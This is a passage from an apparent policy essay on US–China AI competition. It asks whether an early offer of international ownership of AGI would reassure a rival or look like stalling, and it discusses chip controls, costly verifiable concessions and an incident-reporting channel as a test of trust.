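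Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out an international owner for American AI while he is in office. Beijing sounds more open to international bodies and has proposed a cooperation organization of its own, but it hasn't offered to put Chinese models under one.

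Some evidence suggests that neither country has fully committed to a race. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. The November rules, which came after they wrote, weaken the point about chip sales. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

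### Would an early offer calm a rival, or look like a delaying tactic?

An early offer could lower the risk of sabotage by giving the rival something to lose. A government that expected dividends and a vote from an AGI program would damage its own property by attacking it. If some of the data centers were in partner countries, striking those sites would also mean attacking their hosts. A rival that believed the offer would also have less reason to fear that it was about to lose everything, which is the fear most likely to lead to an open attack.

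The leading state would keep building while it negotiated, which could make rivals distrust its offer. In 1946 the United States tested two atomic bombs during the negotiations. In November 2026 it tightened chip controls three days before its president met Xi. Each step may have had good reasons, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington uses talks to keep Beijing quiet while it pulls further ahead. Chip controls help preserve the lead that would make an American offer worth accepting, but they also make the offer harder to believe.

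American officials would have the opposite suspicion. If China was catching up, it could draw out the negotiations and sign nothing until its own models were as good. Delay would favor China only if the American lead was shrinking. Estimates disagree even about the lead's present size, so each government could believe that delay favored the other and be in a hurry.

A rival would find an offer easier to believe if the leading state gave something up during the talks. The leading state could hold its next large training run below an agreed size and let inspectors confirm it. It could also move some of its new chips to a neutral country before anyone signed a treaty. These steps would have to limit what the leading state could do, because, as Patell and Guest argue, a government that planned to cheat would gladly make a gesture that was only generous.

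Rivals can't rely on personal trust between leaders while they wait for a transfer to international ownership. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has about two years left in office, and the transfer would take longer.

In the meantime, the incident channel could provide a low-stakes test of whether each government keeps its promises. If one reported accidents it would have preferred to hide, the other would have some evidence that it does, long before either had to rely on a promise for its survival.
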